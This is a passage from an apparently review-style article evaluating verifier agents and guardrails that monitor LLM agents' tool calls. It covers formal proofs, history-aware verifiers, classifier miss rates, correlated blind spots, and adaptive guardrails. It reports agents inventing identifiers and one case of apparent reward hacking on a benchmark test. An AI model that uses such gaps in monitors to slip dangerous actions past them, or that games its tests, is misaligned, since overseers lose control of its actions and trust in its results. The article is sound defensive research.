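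The larger difficulty is that many agents have no detailed workflow to analyze. If a model may call any tool at any time, the graph contains a path from reading customer data directly to sending an email. Agentproof would correctly report that a violation is possible, but the company would already know that. For such an agent, it is more useful to verify the guard between the model and its tools.

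*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, verifies the guard. A user describes a safety requirement in ordinary language, and a language model writes a guard function in Python and a set of formal conditions the function should meet. The model asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After automatic tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code and tries again.

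The proof has the form of a Hoare triple, {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, which means that if the preconditions *C*pre hold when program *p* starts, the postconditions *C*post will hold when it ends. For the email agent, the function might take as input whether the recipient is external, whether the agent has read customer data, and whether a person has approved the message. A proof could establish that the function refuses every unapproved message to an external recipient if the agent has read customer data. Testing could do the same for three yes-or-no inputs, but a proof can also cover functions with too many input combinations to test.

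The proof does not cover two important steps. A language model wrote the formal conditions, so they may not express what the person meant. A language model also reads the agent's data during the run and fills in the function's inputs. If it misreads a manager's "looks good" about an earlier draft as approval of the current one, it will supply the wrong input, and the verified function will correctly apply the conditions to that input and let the email through.

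The proving software can also be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that many verification tools use to settle logical questions. Some of the solvers reported that no solution existed when one did, which could lead a security analyst to wrongly conclude that no attack is possible. Philipp had AI agents build small checkers, each with its own proof, to confirm the solvers' answers. The design also freezes each specification after review so that the agents writing the code can't weaken it. Philipp notes that freezing a specification does not make it correct. A human still has to read it and decide whether it expresses what the company wants.

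### When the right decision depends on missing history

Even a flawless guard can fail if it receives too little information. Suppose the email agent makes the same call twice, with the same recipient and text, but a manager has approved the email only one of those times. A guard that receives only the call must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong once.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, put this in mathematical form. Let *A* be the pending call, *H* the history before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies with policy given both. A guard that sees only *A* assigns the call a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if it doesn't). The lowest average error it can achieve is

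E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is the uncertainty added by leaving the history out, measured by how much the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same call. In the email example, suppose that 90% of these identical calls follow an approval and 10% do not. The history determines the right answer, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the guard has to answer yes or no, the best it can do is allow every call and be wrong 10% of the time, and a more powerful model with the same input would do no better.

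This situation seems to be common in customer service. Kang and colleagues examined 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool calls, such as whether the customer had confirmed a booking. They then removed the conversation from the input of a verifier based on GPT-5.4. On tasks that required a legitimate change to a booking, the agent's success rate fell from 26% to zero across 104 simulated runs, because the verifier could no longer establish that customers had agreed to anything. On tasks where the agent should have refused, success rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99%.

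A guard doesn't necessarily need the whole history. The three-state automaton, for example, keeps only the part its rule requires. But Kang and colleagues point out that even with the full history, the verifier can still make mistakes.

### Three illustrations of what error rates imply

The guarantee assumes that the automaton recognizes every event correctly. In practice, a model may have to decide whether a file contains customer data or whether a message counts as approval, and it will sometimes be wrong. The check can then fail, and simple arithmetic shows how likely that is for a given error rate. The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements of how often any real system fails.

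Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous. A check misses 17% of dangerous calls and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic estimated for Claude Code's two-stage classifier. On average, it will catch about 8 of the dangerous calls and flag about 40 harmless ones, so only about one in six of its alarms will be real.

The check can still be useful, because a person can review 48 flagged calls far more easily than 10,000 unflagged ones. But if it blocks calls automatically, it will interrupt almost five harmless calls for each dangerous one it stops. For half of the alarms to be real with only 10 dangerous calls, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

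Suppose the agent attempts five dangerous actions in one run, and the check misses each with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all five is 0.83 to the power 5, or 39%, so there is a 61% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes that the agent carries on after each block. If the first block ends the run, a dangerous action gets through only if the check misses the first one, which has a 17% chance. In this example, halting the agent is much safer than returning a helpful error message and letting it continue.

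The result also depends on how many of the actions must succeed to cause harm. If all five must succeed, the chance is 0.17 to the power 5, or about 1 in 7,000. The misses may also not be independent. A check that misses a dangerous command once may miss it every time, and then five attempts are hardly more dangerous than one. Sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over a run, are another way to handle repeated attempts.

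The last illustration concerns shared blind spots. A company might add a second checker and let an action through only if both approve. If each misses a fraction *m* of dangerous actions and their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The *m*² is the chance of two independent misses, and the rest is the extra chance from shared mistakes. With *m* at 17%, 2.9% of dangerous actions get past both checkers if their errors are uncorrelated. That rises to 10% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 17% at a correlation of 1, where the second checker adds nothing. Two copies of one model reading the same trace could plausibly have more correlated errors than a model paired with a simple rule, but researchers have to measure the actual correlation.

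The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker flags 0.4% of harmless calls and these errors are unrelated, the pair will flag about 0.8%. In the example with 10,000 calls, the company would catch between one and two more dangerous actions on average, but it would block about 80 harmless calls instead of 40.

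## Experiments on verifier agents

Most verifier agents that researchers have tested use a block-and-revise loop. In the email example, the agent proposes a message to a customer. Software holds the message and gives it to the verifier, along with the company's policy and whatever else the designer thinks the verifier needs. If the verifier approves the message, it goes out. If the verifier rejects it, the agent receives the reason, for example that the manager approved only an earlier draft. The agent can then ask the manager for a new approval, rewrite the email or give up. Because the agent and the verifier could disagree forever, the designer also limits the number of attempts and decides whether the software then ends the run, calls in a person or lets the last proposal through.

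Two studies from 2026 tested the loop on similar customer-service tasks, and their results at first seem to conflict on whether agents make good use of a rejection.

### Many rejections, few safe successes

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated conversations covering 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with another model playing the customer. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model called tools directly. The second added a planner, which chose the next step, and a verifier with general instructions. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. In each run, the same model filled every role except the customer, so the verifier was always a copy of the agent.

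The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without breaking a rule.

| | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

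Sah and colleagues emphasize that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations while safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. But safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and it never fell when they added one. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as runs without one. Some of that increase must come from the planner, which was only used in runs with a verifier.

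The paper's introduction and conclusion present the 94% figure as a share of episodes, but its results section defines it as the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier stopped before they ran. The figure is also the highest value, from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

Even as a share of proposals, the 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. According to the study's audit, 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained made-up data, such as an invented customer identifier, so at least 280 of the 345 runs in any one arrangement contained a violation that got through. If those were the 6% that the verifier missed, it must have blocked more than 4,000 others. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, and over 95% of these contained just one rejection. The 94% figure therefore probably excludes most of the made-up identifiers.

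This may be because the verifier's instructions require it to approve any tool that searches for customer data, which the agent needs to find out who the customer is. In the paper's main example of a made-up identifier, the agent invents a customer's details and enters them into such a tool. That run had no verifier, but a verifier that followed its instructions would have approved the search.

The rule for ending disagreements, under which the software accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, made almost no difference. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached the limit, and counting them as failures changed the result of only one run. More attempts would probably not have helped either, because in those 28 runs the verifier gave the same reason all three times. In a separate retail test, raising the limit on conversation length from 15 turns to 30 increased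 GPT-OSS-20B's success rate only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80 turns, brought no more improvement.

In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, rejections by the verifier seem to have been a small part of why agents failed. The agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong during a run, and 18.7% when the only problem was a rejection. They completed 13.1% when the only problem was an error from the tools themselves, such as a badly formed request, and 7.7% when both problems occurred. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at recovering from a rejection, because they failed after nearly 85% of interventions, but these agents also failed most of the time without one. The completion rates include unsafe successes, and harder tasks may attract more rejections, so they don't isolate the effect of a rejection.

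### A verifier that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues tested their verifier, PolicyGuard, with much stronger models. PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that would change data, such as booking or canceling a flight. For each one, it reads the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for that tool, which a language model writes from the policy in advance. When PolicyGuard blocks a call, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing and what to do next. As in the other study, the agent and the verifier ran on the same model.

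The researchers ran 50 simulated airline tasks four times each and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded every time. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into ordinary Python checks.

| Share of tasks solved in all four trials | Agent alone | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
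| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard made the agents better at refusing forbidden requests, but there is little sign that it made them better at completing legitimate ones. In 24 of the tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse. Without a verifier, the three agents solved 18, 23 and 18 of these, and with PolicyGuard each solved all 24. The other 26 tasks call for a legitimate change to a booking. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of these with or without PolicyGuard, Gemini solved 6 either way, and Claude went from 13 to 15.

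The perfect refusal score was also partly due to luck. Kang and colleagues found two cases in which PolicyGuard wrongly approved a call on a refusal task. In one it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover the fare, and in the other it accepted a flight that didn't exist on that date. The airline's simulated booking system rejected both calls, so neither counted as a failure.

Requiring an agent to succeed on all four attempts at a task measures consistency as well as skill. On single attempts, the gains were smaller. GPT-5.4 rose from 64% to 71% and Claude from 81.5% to 84.5%, while Gemini fell from 70% to 69.5%. Gemini solved about as many tasks per attempt as before, but more often the same ones. That could still help a company, since a task the agent fails every time is easier to find and hand to a person than one it fails at random.

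With only 50 tasks, the estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 12-point gain runs from 2 to 24 points, and Gemini's runs from 0 to 26. Claude's gain was the smallest, so the researchers ran four more trials with and without the verifier. Its average success rate rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. Across all three models, 20 results changed from unsolved to solved and 5 changed the other way. If the verifier had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. However, this pooled test counts the same 50 tasks three times, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies if the same few tasks improved for several models.

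The improvement mostly disappeared outside the airline tasks. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, and the agent solved one more task in each set with PolicyGuard than without it. They class 88 of the telecom tasks as calling for a refusal, and the agent solved 8 of those without the verifier and 9 with it. A version of PolicyGuard that had the policy but no checklist lowered the retail score from 59.6% to 54.4% and the telecom score from 19.3% to 14.9%.

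### Static code and self-checking

ToolGuard's Python checks examine the details of a tool call and can look up facts in the database, but they don't have access to the conversation. They blocked 71% to 79% of the changes that agents attempted, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Many of those blocks must have been mistakes, because with ToolGuard, Claude solved only 5 of the 26 tasks that called for a legitimate change, down from 13.

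This is a good reason to be cautious about writing a whole policy as code, but a weaker reason to be cautious about code in general. About a third of the airline's requirements, such as a limit of five passengers per booking, don't depend on the conversation or earlier tool calls, so a line of code can check each of them. Kang and colleagues did not test using code for the rules it can check and a model for the rest.

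One experiment tested whether a separate verifier was necessary. GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending call, with the same policy and checklist, before proceeding. It solved 25 of 50 tasks (50%) this way, compared with 23 (46%) without any check and 29 (58%) with PolicyGuard. The order is plausible, but the gap between self-checking and a separate verifier is four tasks on one model, and it could easily change in a repeat.

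PolicyGuard itself made some pedantic mistakes. With Gemini, it once rejected a customer's clear confirmation because it was a sentence instead of the single word "yes". The agent had solved that task in all four trials without the verifier, but solved it in only one trial with the verifier. Some of these errors probably came from the checklists. When the researchers compared the checklists with the airline's policy, 34 of 43 requirements matched exactly, 8 matched partly and one was missing. The checklists also listed three free bags for some passengers instead of four.

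The verifier raised the cost of 200 runs modestly, from $10.83 to $13.08 for GPT-5.4 and by about 7% for Claude and Gemini. It also added an average of 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4, 19 for Claude and 45 for Gemini, which may matter more to a waiting customer. A smaller verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, shortened the typical check from 7.9 seconds to 2.6 and kept half of the gain. When Kang and colleagues subjected GPT-5.4 to three kinds of attack on the refusal tasks, it solved 88% to 96% of the tasks with PolicyGuard and 67% to 75% without it.

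### Why the two studies seem to clash

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counted. Sah and colleagues call a run safe only if their audit finds no broken rule anywhere in it. Kang and colleagues check the final state of the database and some of what the agent told the customer, so an agent can skip a required step and still pass. On the legitimate-change tasks, agents skipped a required look-up before 15% to 34% of the changes they made without PolicyGuard, and before 4% to 29% with it, depending on the model.

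The closest comparison is therefore the share of tasks completed on a single attempt, whether or not the agent broke a rule. Sah and colleagues' rule-based verifier changed this share by −3.4 to +0.6 points, and PolicyGuard changed it by −0.5 to +7 points. These results are much closer than "below 5%" and "up 12 points" suggest.

The rest of the gap could have several causes. The most obvious is the agents' ability. On single attempts without a verifier, the frontier models completed 64% to 82% of their airline tasks, while the small models completed 23% to 29% of theirs. A good explanation of what went wrong is little use to an agent that can't do the task. But Kang and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, GPT-5.4 mini, and its score rose by more than any frontier model's, from 20% to 36%. Nearly all of that gain again came from refusals, which rose from 9 to 16 out of 24, while legitimate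 changes rose from 1 to 2 out of 26.

The verifiers may also have had different information. The prompt that Sah and colleagues published for their verifier has a place for the plan and the proposed action but not for the conversation. If the verifier received nothing else, it was limited in the same way as the version of PolicyGuard without the conversation, with which the agent completed no legitimate changes. But in one of Sah and colleagues' examples, the verifier cites the booking date and fare type, so it may have received more than the published prompt shows.

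How much a verifier helps also depends on how many tasks call for a refusal. Blocking the forbidden request is usually enough to solve those tasks, whereas on others the agent still has work to do after a block. Nearly half of PolicyGuard's airline tasks called for a refusal but only 7 of its 114 retail tasks did, which could explain why the verifier helped so little in retail.

Since both teams used one model as agent and verifier, that choice cannot explain the difference between them.

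The easiest next step would be to run Sah and colleagues' audit on PolicyGuard's recorded conversations and count how many of its successes broke a rule. A full test would run small and frontier agents on the same tasks with no verifier, with a verifier that sees only the proposed call, and with one that sees the whole conversation. It would use the same planner in every run and score each run by both task success and the audit. If small agents improved once the verifier could read the conversation, the main problem was missing information, but if only the frontier agents improved, it was a lack of ability in the small ones.

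Such an experiment should also include a simple program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result or from the customer. Sah and colleagues proposed this kind of check for made-up identifiers but did not test one. The check would target the most common violation in their retail data and would not depend on a small model's judgment.

Another option is to replace a forbidden tool call instead of rejecting it. Agent-C, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, steers the model to a permitted call while it is still writing the call. On retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agent never has to recover from a rejection, but somebody has to write the rules in formal logic first.

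### Checks on finished work

A verifier can also inspect the result after the agent has finished. This is too late to stop an email from being sent, but it suits work such as software, where a person can throw away a bad result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a certificate listing what it checked and what it found, while many other verifiers return only a score.

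Six model-based roles share the work, and ordinary software controls what each can see. One role breaks the agent's work into claims. Another reads the original task, without seeing the agent's account of what it did, and lists the conditions that an acceptable result must meet. This prevents an agent from replacing the goal with an easier one unnoticed. A critic looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. The remaining roles choose a way to test each condition, run the test and review the evidence. The software then applies fixed rules to reach the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly. If the only evidence is the agent's own log, the result stays "unverified".

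For the main test, Sun and colleagues used 445 recorded runs, five for each of 89 programming and data tasks in a command-line environment. The verifier had to pick the best of the five runs for each task. On 53 tasks, all five runs had passed or all five had failed, so the choice made no difference. On the other 36, the certificate system picked a passing run 30 times. A verifier that used the same underlying model to score the recorded runs picked a passing run 24 times. The best published version of that scoring method, which used a different model, did so about 28 times.

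The scoring somewhat favors certificates, because a task counted as a success if a passing run was among those tied for first place, and ties are much more likely with five possible verdicts than with finely graded scores. Certificates do make errors easier to diagnose. Of the six misses, two occurred because the verifier relied on data the agent had produced, two because it read a requirement too literally, and two because it could not run the decisive test.

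One certificate also revealed a weakness in the benchmark. The task was to write a fast program for a matrix calculation, and the agent's program had passed the official tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a valid input for which the program gave a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test. It could also have been an ordinary numerical bug, although the agent's own stress test had found a similar failure before the agent delivered the program.

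The team also let an agent consult the verifier while it worked. Each task ran once with the verifier and once without.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software security) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Over the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that verification itself caused the improvement. The agent with the verifier took about ten times as long, and on the first two benchmarks the software sent it back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate. An agent without the verifier might have closed some of the gap if given ten times as long, but Sun and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

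### Faster and simpler checks

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a much faster check. TrustBench asks the agent how confident it is, then adjusts the stated confidence using the agent's past record, since some models are regularly overconfident. It combines this with other tests, such as whether a cited source exists and is recent, and then allows the action, issues a warning or blocks it. A typical check takes less than 200 milliseconds, and the researchers report that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87%.

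That number means less than it seems to. The "actions" were answers to questions from three datasets on medicine, finance and common misconceptions. Harmful answers included unsafe or unsupported advice on doses, financial transactions that broke regulations, and false or unsupported statements, so a wrong answer about a popular myth counted as a harmful action. TrustBench also tests whether a claim has support, so the test overlaps with part of the definition of harm.

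Sharma and colleagues started from a set of answers already identified as harmful and measured how many remained, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. They say that wrongful blocks were rare and that agents still completed most tasks, but they give no figures for either and do not report how many answers they tested. The most useful result may be that the agent's corrected confidence, used alone, reduced harm only slightly, so nearly all of the benefit came from the other tests.

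The *VReAct* pilot examined how much of a verifier's work needs a model. It gave an agent based on a small, 8-billion-parameter model five questions that each required a chain of four facts. The checks written as fixed program logic were very simple, such as whether there was an answer and whether it was the right type (a person for a "who" question, for example). Some versions added a model as judge.

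Across 47 runs, fixed checks led to eight of the nine corrections, and the judge led to the other. In that case the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and the researchers later wrote a three-line program to catch the same mistake. The judge also rejected all five plans it reviewed, usually because the plan could not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do.

Without verification, the agent never produced an answer in 20 runs because it kept calling tools until it reached a limit. With the fixed checks and no planner, it answered eight times out of ten and declined to answer the other two. The second five runs repeated the first five exactly, so this amounts to answering four questions out of five. The version with checks also had controls that the plain agent lacked, including one that refused to repeat an identical search. That control alone could have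 stopped the endless searching, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the added controls. No version gave a wrong answer with confidence, so the pilot couldn't test whether a judge would catch one, which is the main reason to have a judge.

### Whether verifiers share the agent's blind spots

*VReAct* attributes its judge's poor performance to the judge running on the same model as the agent and reading the same evidence. Sun and colleagues raise a related concern, that a verifier may favor work from its own model family. They cite, among other research, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025).

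Their own experiment offers a little direct evidence. They took several tasks on which the verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, had made mistakes and repeated the check with GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra corrected two of the errors they describe. On one run, Luna had treated the agent's own calculation as proof that its answer was right, while Terra declined to confirm it. But both models approved a database repair based on data that the agent had itself repaired, and both rejected a correct video program because they read a rule about permitted software too literally. The researchers chose these tasks because Luna had failed on them, and both models come from OpenAI, so the cases show that shared errors occur but not how common they are.

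Kang and colleagues' results show that a verifier can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agent. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, a separate verifier beat self-checking, perhaps because verifying was its only job and it had no part in making the plan. But the researchers never paired an agent with a verifier from another company, so the results don't show whether a different model would have caught more errors. The two wrong approvals, of the gift card and the nonexistent flight, are what one would expect if a verifier accepts the reasoning of an agent that runs on the same model, but a verifier from another company might have accepted it too.

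Verifiers can also share errors because they share instructions. All three PolicyGuard verifiers used checklists written by GPT-5.4 that contained the wrong number of free bags. Replacing a verifier's model would not correct the error in its checklist.

None of these studies measured the correlation between two checkers' misses, which determines how much a second checker adds, as the theory section explained. To measure it, researchers could give verifiers from several companies the same set of dangerous actions, produced by agents from each of those companies. They could count how often two verifiers missed the same action and test whether a verifier missed more actions from agents that ran on its own model.

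### How certain the evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues is the broadest attempt to judge this evidence, and it gave its lowest grade to seven of nine main claims. The team searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. PolicyGuard came out in June, after the search.

One person did the original screening. In September, three of the review's authors independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed on 32 of 37 records. The repeated search turned up ten studies that all three considered eligible and that the original search had missed, though they were available in May. Some of these were on agents that guard other agents. The repeated search also found only 13 of the 38 studies in the review. The 38 are therefore better understood as a sample of the field than as a complete list.

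The GRADE scale has four levels, from High to Very Low. Dantas and colleagues started each claim at High and lowered it one level for each of these problems it had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The finding about the verifier tax fell three levels to Very Low because it rests on one study of one simulated benchmark, and the reviewers judged that the study had methodological limits. In the review, Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

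The review's wording of that finding is also doubtful. It grades the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but safe success did not fall in any of Sah and colleagues' eight comparisons. It attributes the poor results to agents looking for other unsafe routes after a block, but GPT-OSS-20B completed about the same share of its retail tasks unsafely with no verifier to block it (21.2%) as with the rule-based one (20.9%).

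GRADE normally starts evidence from observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues argue that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is more controlled than an observational study, but they advise stricter readers to lower each rating by one level. This would move the two claims they rated Moderate down to Low. Those claims, neither of which is about verifiers, are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually get the grammar right when they translate rules into formal logic.

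## Experiments on adaptive guardrails

The verifiers in those experiments worked from a fixed policy, whereas an adaptive guardrail changes as it runs. It may approve an email on Friday using a different check from the one it used for a similar email on Monday. Researchers have built several kinds of adaptive guardrail, and they differ mainly in which part can change.

### Fixed rules, and what can change instead

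*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing fixed rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, one rule triggers before a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules stop the run or make the agent reconsider. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

With handwritten rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the test. It completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.6% without them. In a test of risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run (79%). The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw being tested. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.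 They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well fixed rules work against hazards known in advance.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive guardrail that writes safety checks, stores them and revises them when a similar action comes up again.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the requirements fixed and writes new code to apply them to each request, for a hospital agent among others. If an administrator asks for a patient's lab results, a language model reads the access policy and the agent's log, plans the check and writes a short program, using a few stored examples of earlier checks. The program compares the databases the agent used with those an administrator may see, and denies the request. Unlike VeriGuard, GuardAgent does not try to prove that its code meets a specification before running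 it.

A guardrail can also adjust permissions to the person asking. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, give each user a trust score between 0 and 1:

*T* = *ηA* + (1 − *η*)*D*.

Here *A* is trust based on credentials that outside authorities have verified, *D* is trust based on the user's past conduct, and *η* is the weight on the credentials. Recent conduct counts more than old conduct, and unsafe requests can count more than safe ones. If a request breaks the ordinary safety rules, the system answers only if *T* reaches a threshold *β*, which can vary with the estimated risk. In one demonstration, the threshold was 0.8 for hazardous information and 0.95 for the most dangerous details.

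Hu and colleagues tested this on chat questions from invented users. The system refused 2.5% of the sensitive questions that highly trusted users asked within their own field, and answered 0.8% of the sensitive questions they asked outside it. Llama Guard 3, a fixed content filter from Meta, allowed about 4% of both kinds, but it is a weak comparison because it was built to judge content and not credentials. The experiment involved no tool calls, and trust in a user is at best indirect evidence about an agent, since the agent can misread a trusted user's instruction.

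### One request through AGrail

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a report into a folder that already contains a different file with the same name. Moving the report would overwrite that file.

The agent proposes the move command, and AGrail holds it. A small language model first restates the command in general terms, as moving a file from one place to another. AGrail uses this description to search its memory for checks it has applied to similar actions.

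A model called the Analyzer then compares any stored checks with the user's request and with general safety criteria for keeping information confidential, accurate and available. If no stored check fits, it writes a new one, such as "confirm that no file with this name exists at the destination". It can also add a missing check to an old list or merge two overlapping checks.

A second copy of the model, the Executor, goes through the list and can delete any check it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. It answers each remaining check by reasoning or by calling a tool. Here it runs a short program that looks in the destination folder and finds the existing file. A single failed check blocks the action, so the move does not go ahead.

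AGrail then stores the revised list. The next time an agent tries to move a file, the list will already include the check for an existing file. But if the Executor had wrongly deleted that check, AGrail would have stored the list without it. The two models revise the memory without waiting for anyone to confirm whether the action was dangerous.

### What the early tests found

The results for GuardAgent and AGrail are dated, because they come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both papers use a test with six written rules for web agents, such as a rule that a user without a driver's license can't rent a car. The error rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

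| Six-rule web test | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | 20% | 0% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 2% | about 1% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt and one example | 1% | 1% |

A plain prompt did as well as AGrail, which is not surprising, since the rules already contained all the information the guardrail needed. GuardAgent did better than a plain prompt when both used GPT-4, but switching to the newer model removed most of the errors without any guard code.

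AGrail had a clearer advantage when the danger depended on the state of the computer. Luo and colleagues built 100 operating-system tasks, including 20 in which an ordinary-looking action would do damage, such as overwriting a file. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail missed one of these 20 (5%) and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. The same model with a plain prompt missed 20% and blocked half of the harmless actions. AGrail's ability to inspect files may explain this difference as much as its memory does. On a separate test with web pages built to steal users' data, AGrail missed 6% of one type of attack and 28% of another, and blocked 13% of harmless actions.

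To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers ran AGrail on part of the six-rule test in three ways: without memory, with a fixed memory it had built from other examples, and with a memory it kept updating during the test.

| Score (%) | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 95.6 | 67.9 |
| Frozen memory | 96.5 | 70.9 |
| Changing memory | 99.1 | 84.1 |

Memory helped, especially with the weaker model, but most of the gain disappeared when the memory was frozen. This is a problem for anyone who wants to deploy the same version of a guardrail that they tested.

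### Learning from mistakes

Several systems from 2026 use evidence of a guardrail's errors to improve it. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with AgentSpec's expert rules and a set of agent runs that people labeled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules misjudged. A logic solver then looks for a simple combination of conditions that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec turns these conditions into possible edits to the rules, tests them on the labeled runs and keeps the best.

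For example, a rule might block every destructive file command. If it keeps blocking the deletion of temporary files, AutoSpec can add an exception for them. If it misses another way of deleting a folder, AutoSpec can extend the rule to cover it. A person can still read the revised rule.

Ma and colleagues compared the edited rules with the original ones and with a language model that received some of the labeled runs as examples. The table shows how many runs each method misjudged.

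| | Code: unsafe runs missed | Code: safe runs flagged | Household: unsafe runs missed (of 52) | Household: safe runs flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 1 | 31 | 35 (67%) | 0 (0%) |
| Language model with examples | 12 | 0 | 4 (8%) | 9 (19%) |
| AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 3 (6%) | 4 (8%) |

These numbers may be too favorable. Ma and colleagues present them as results on runs that AutoSpec had not learned from, but the household counts add up to all 100 runs in the dataset. In both domains, AutoSpec's final scores are also identical to its scores on the runs it learned from. The table may therefore show how well the rules fit the training examples. The code test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had a model write the safe programs to avoid the conditions the rules look for.

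The row for the expert rules is more informative. These handwritten rules stopped every household hazard in AgentSpec's own evaluation but missed two-thirds of the unsafe runs in AutoSpec's. Both studies took their household tasks from the same benchmark, but AutoSpec's runs came from a newer model and its team applied its own labels, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the result is good evidence that fixed rules can fail badly outside the cases their author had in mind, which is the main argument for adaptation.

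A company can also retrain the guardrail itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor retrains a small classifier that screens conversations. The system looks for groups of at least 30 messages that are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and people decide whether each group represents a new threat. Other models then write roughly 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones include near misses, such as advice against gambling when the new threat is help with gambling, so that the classifier does not learn to block the whole subject.

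An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. This shows that a company can run an adaptive guardrail in a real product. But the classifier judges messages, not tool calls, so the results don't show how well the method would protect an agent's actions.

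### Good judgments, unchanged outcomes

All of these tests measure whether a guardrail judges an action or a run correctly. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) also measured whether those judgments made an agent's completed work safer. Its guardrail was a fixed, prompted model, but adaptive guardrails would face the same problem.

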